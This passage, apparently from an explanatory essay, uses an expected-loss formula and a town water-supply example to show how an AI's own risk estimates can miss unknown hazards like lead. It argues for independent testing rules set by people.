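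A trial before the decision can help. Suppose a plan has a probability p of causing a permanent loss L, and a trial would reveal the danger with probability d. The trial is worth its cost c if

$$p\, d\, L > c$$

With p = 1 per cent, d = 80 per cent and L = 1,000 points, the trial is worth up to 8 points. But an AI makes this calculation with its own estimate of p. If its model has no concept of lead, it may put p at zero and skip even a trial that would use up very few points, although this is the case where a test is most needed.

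People can avoid this by setting rules that do not depend on the AI's estimates. The town could require every new source to supply a single street for a month while an independent laboratory tests the water for a long list of substances, whether or not the AI expects to find them. The rule would delay every good source by a month and put one street at risk. It could also miss harms that appear only after years or when the whole town uses the source. Lead builds up in the body slowly, so the residents of that street might notice nothing in a month, and the town would learn of the danger only if the laboratory tested for lead.
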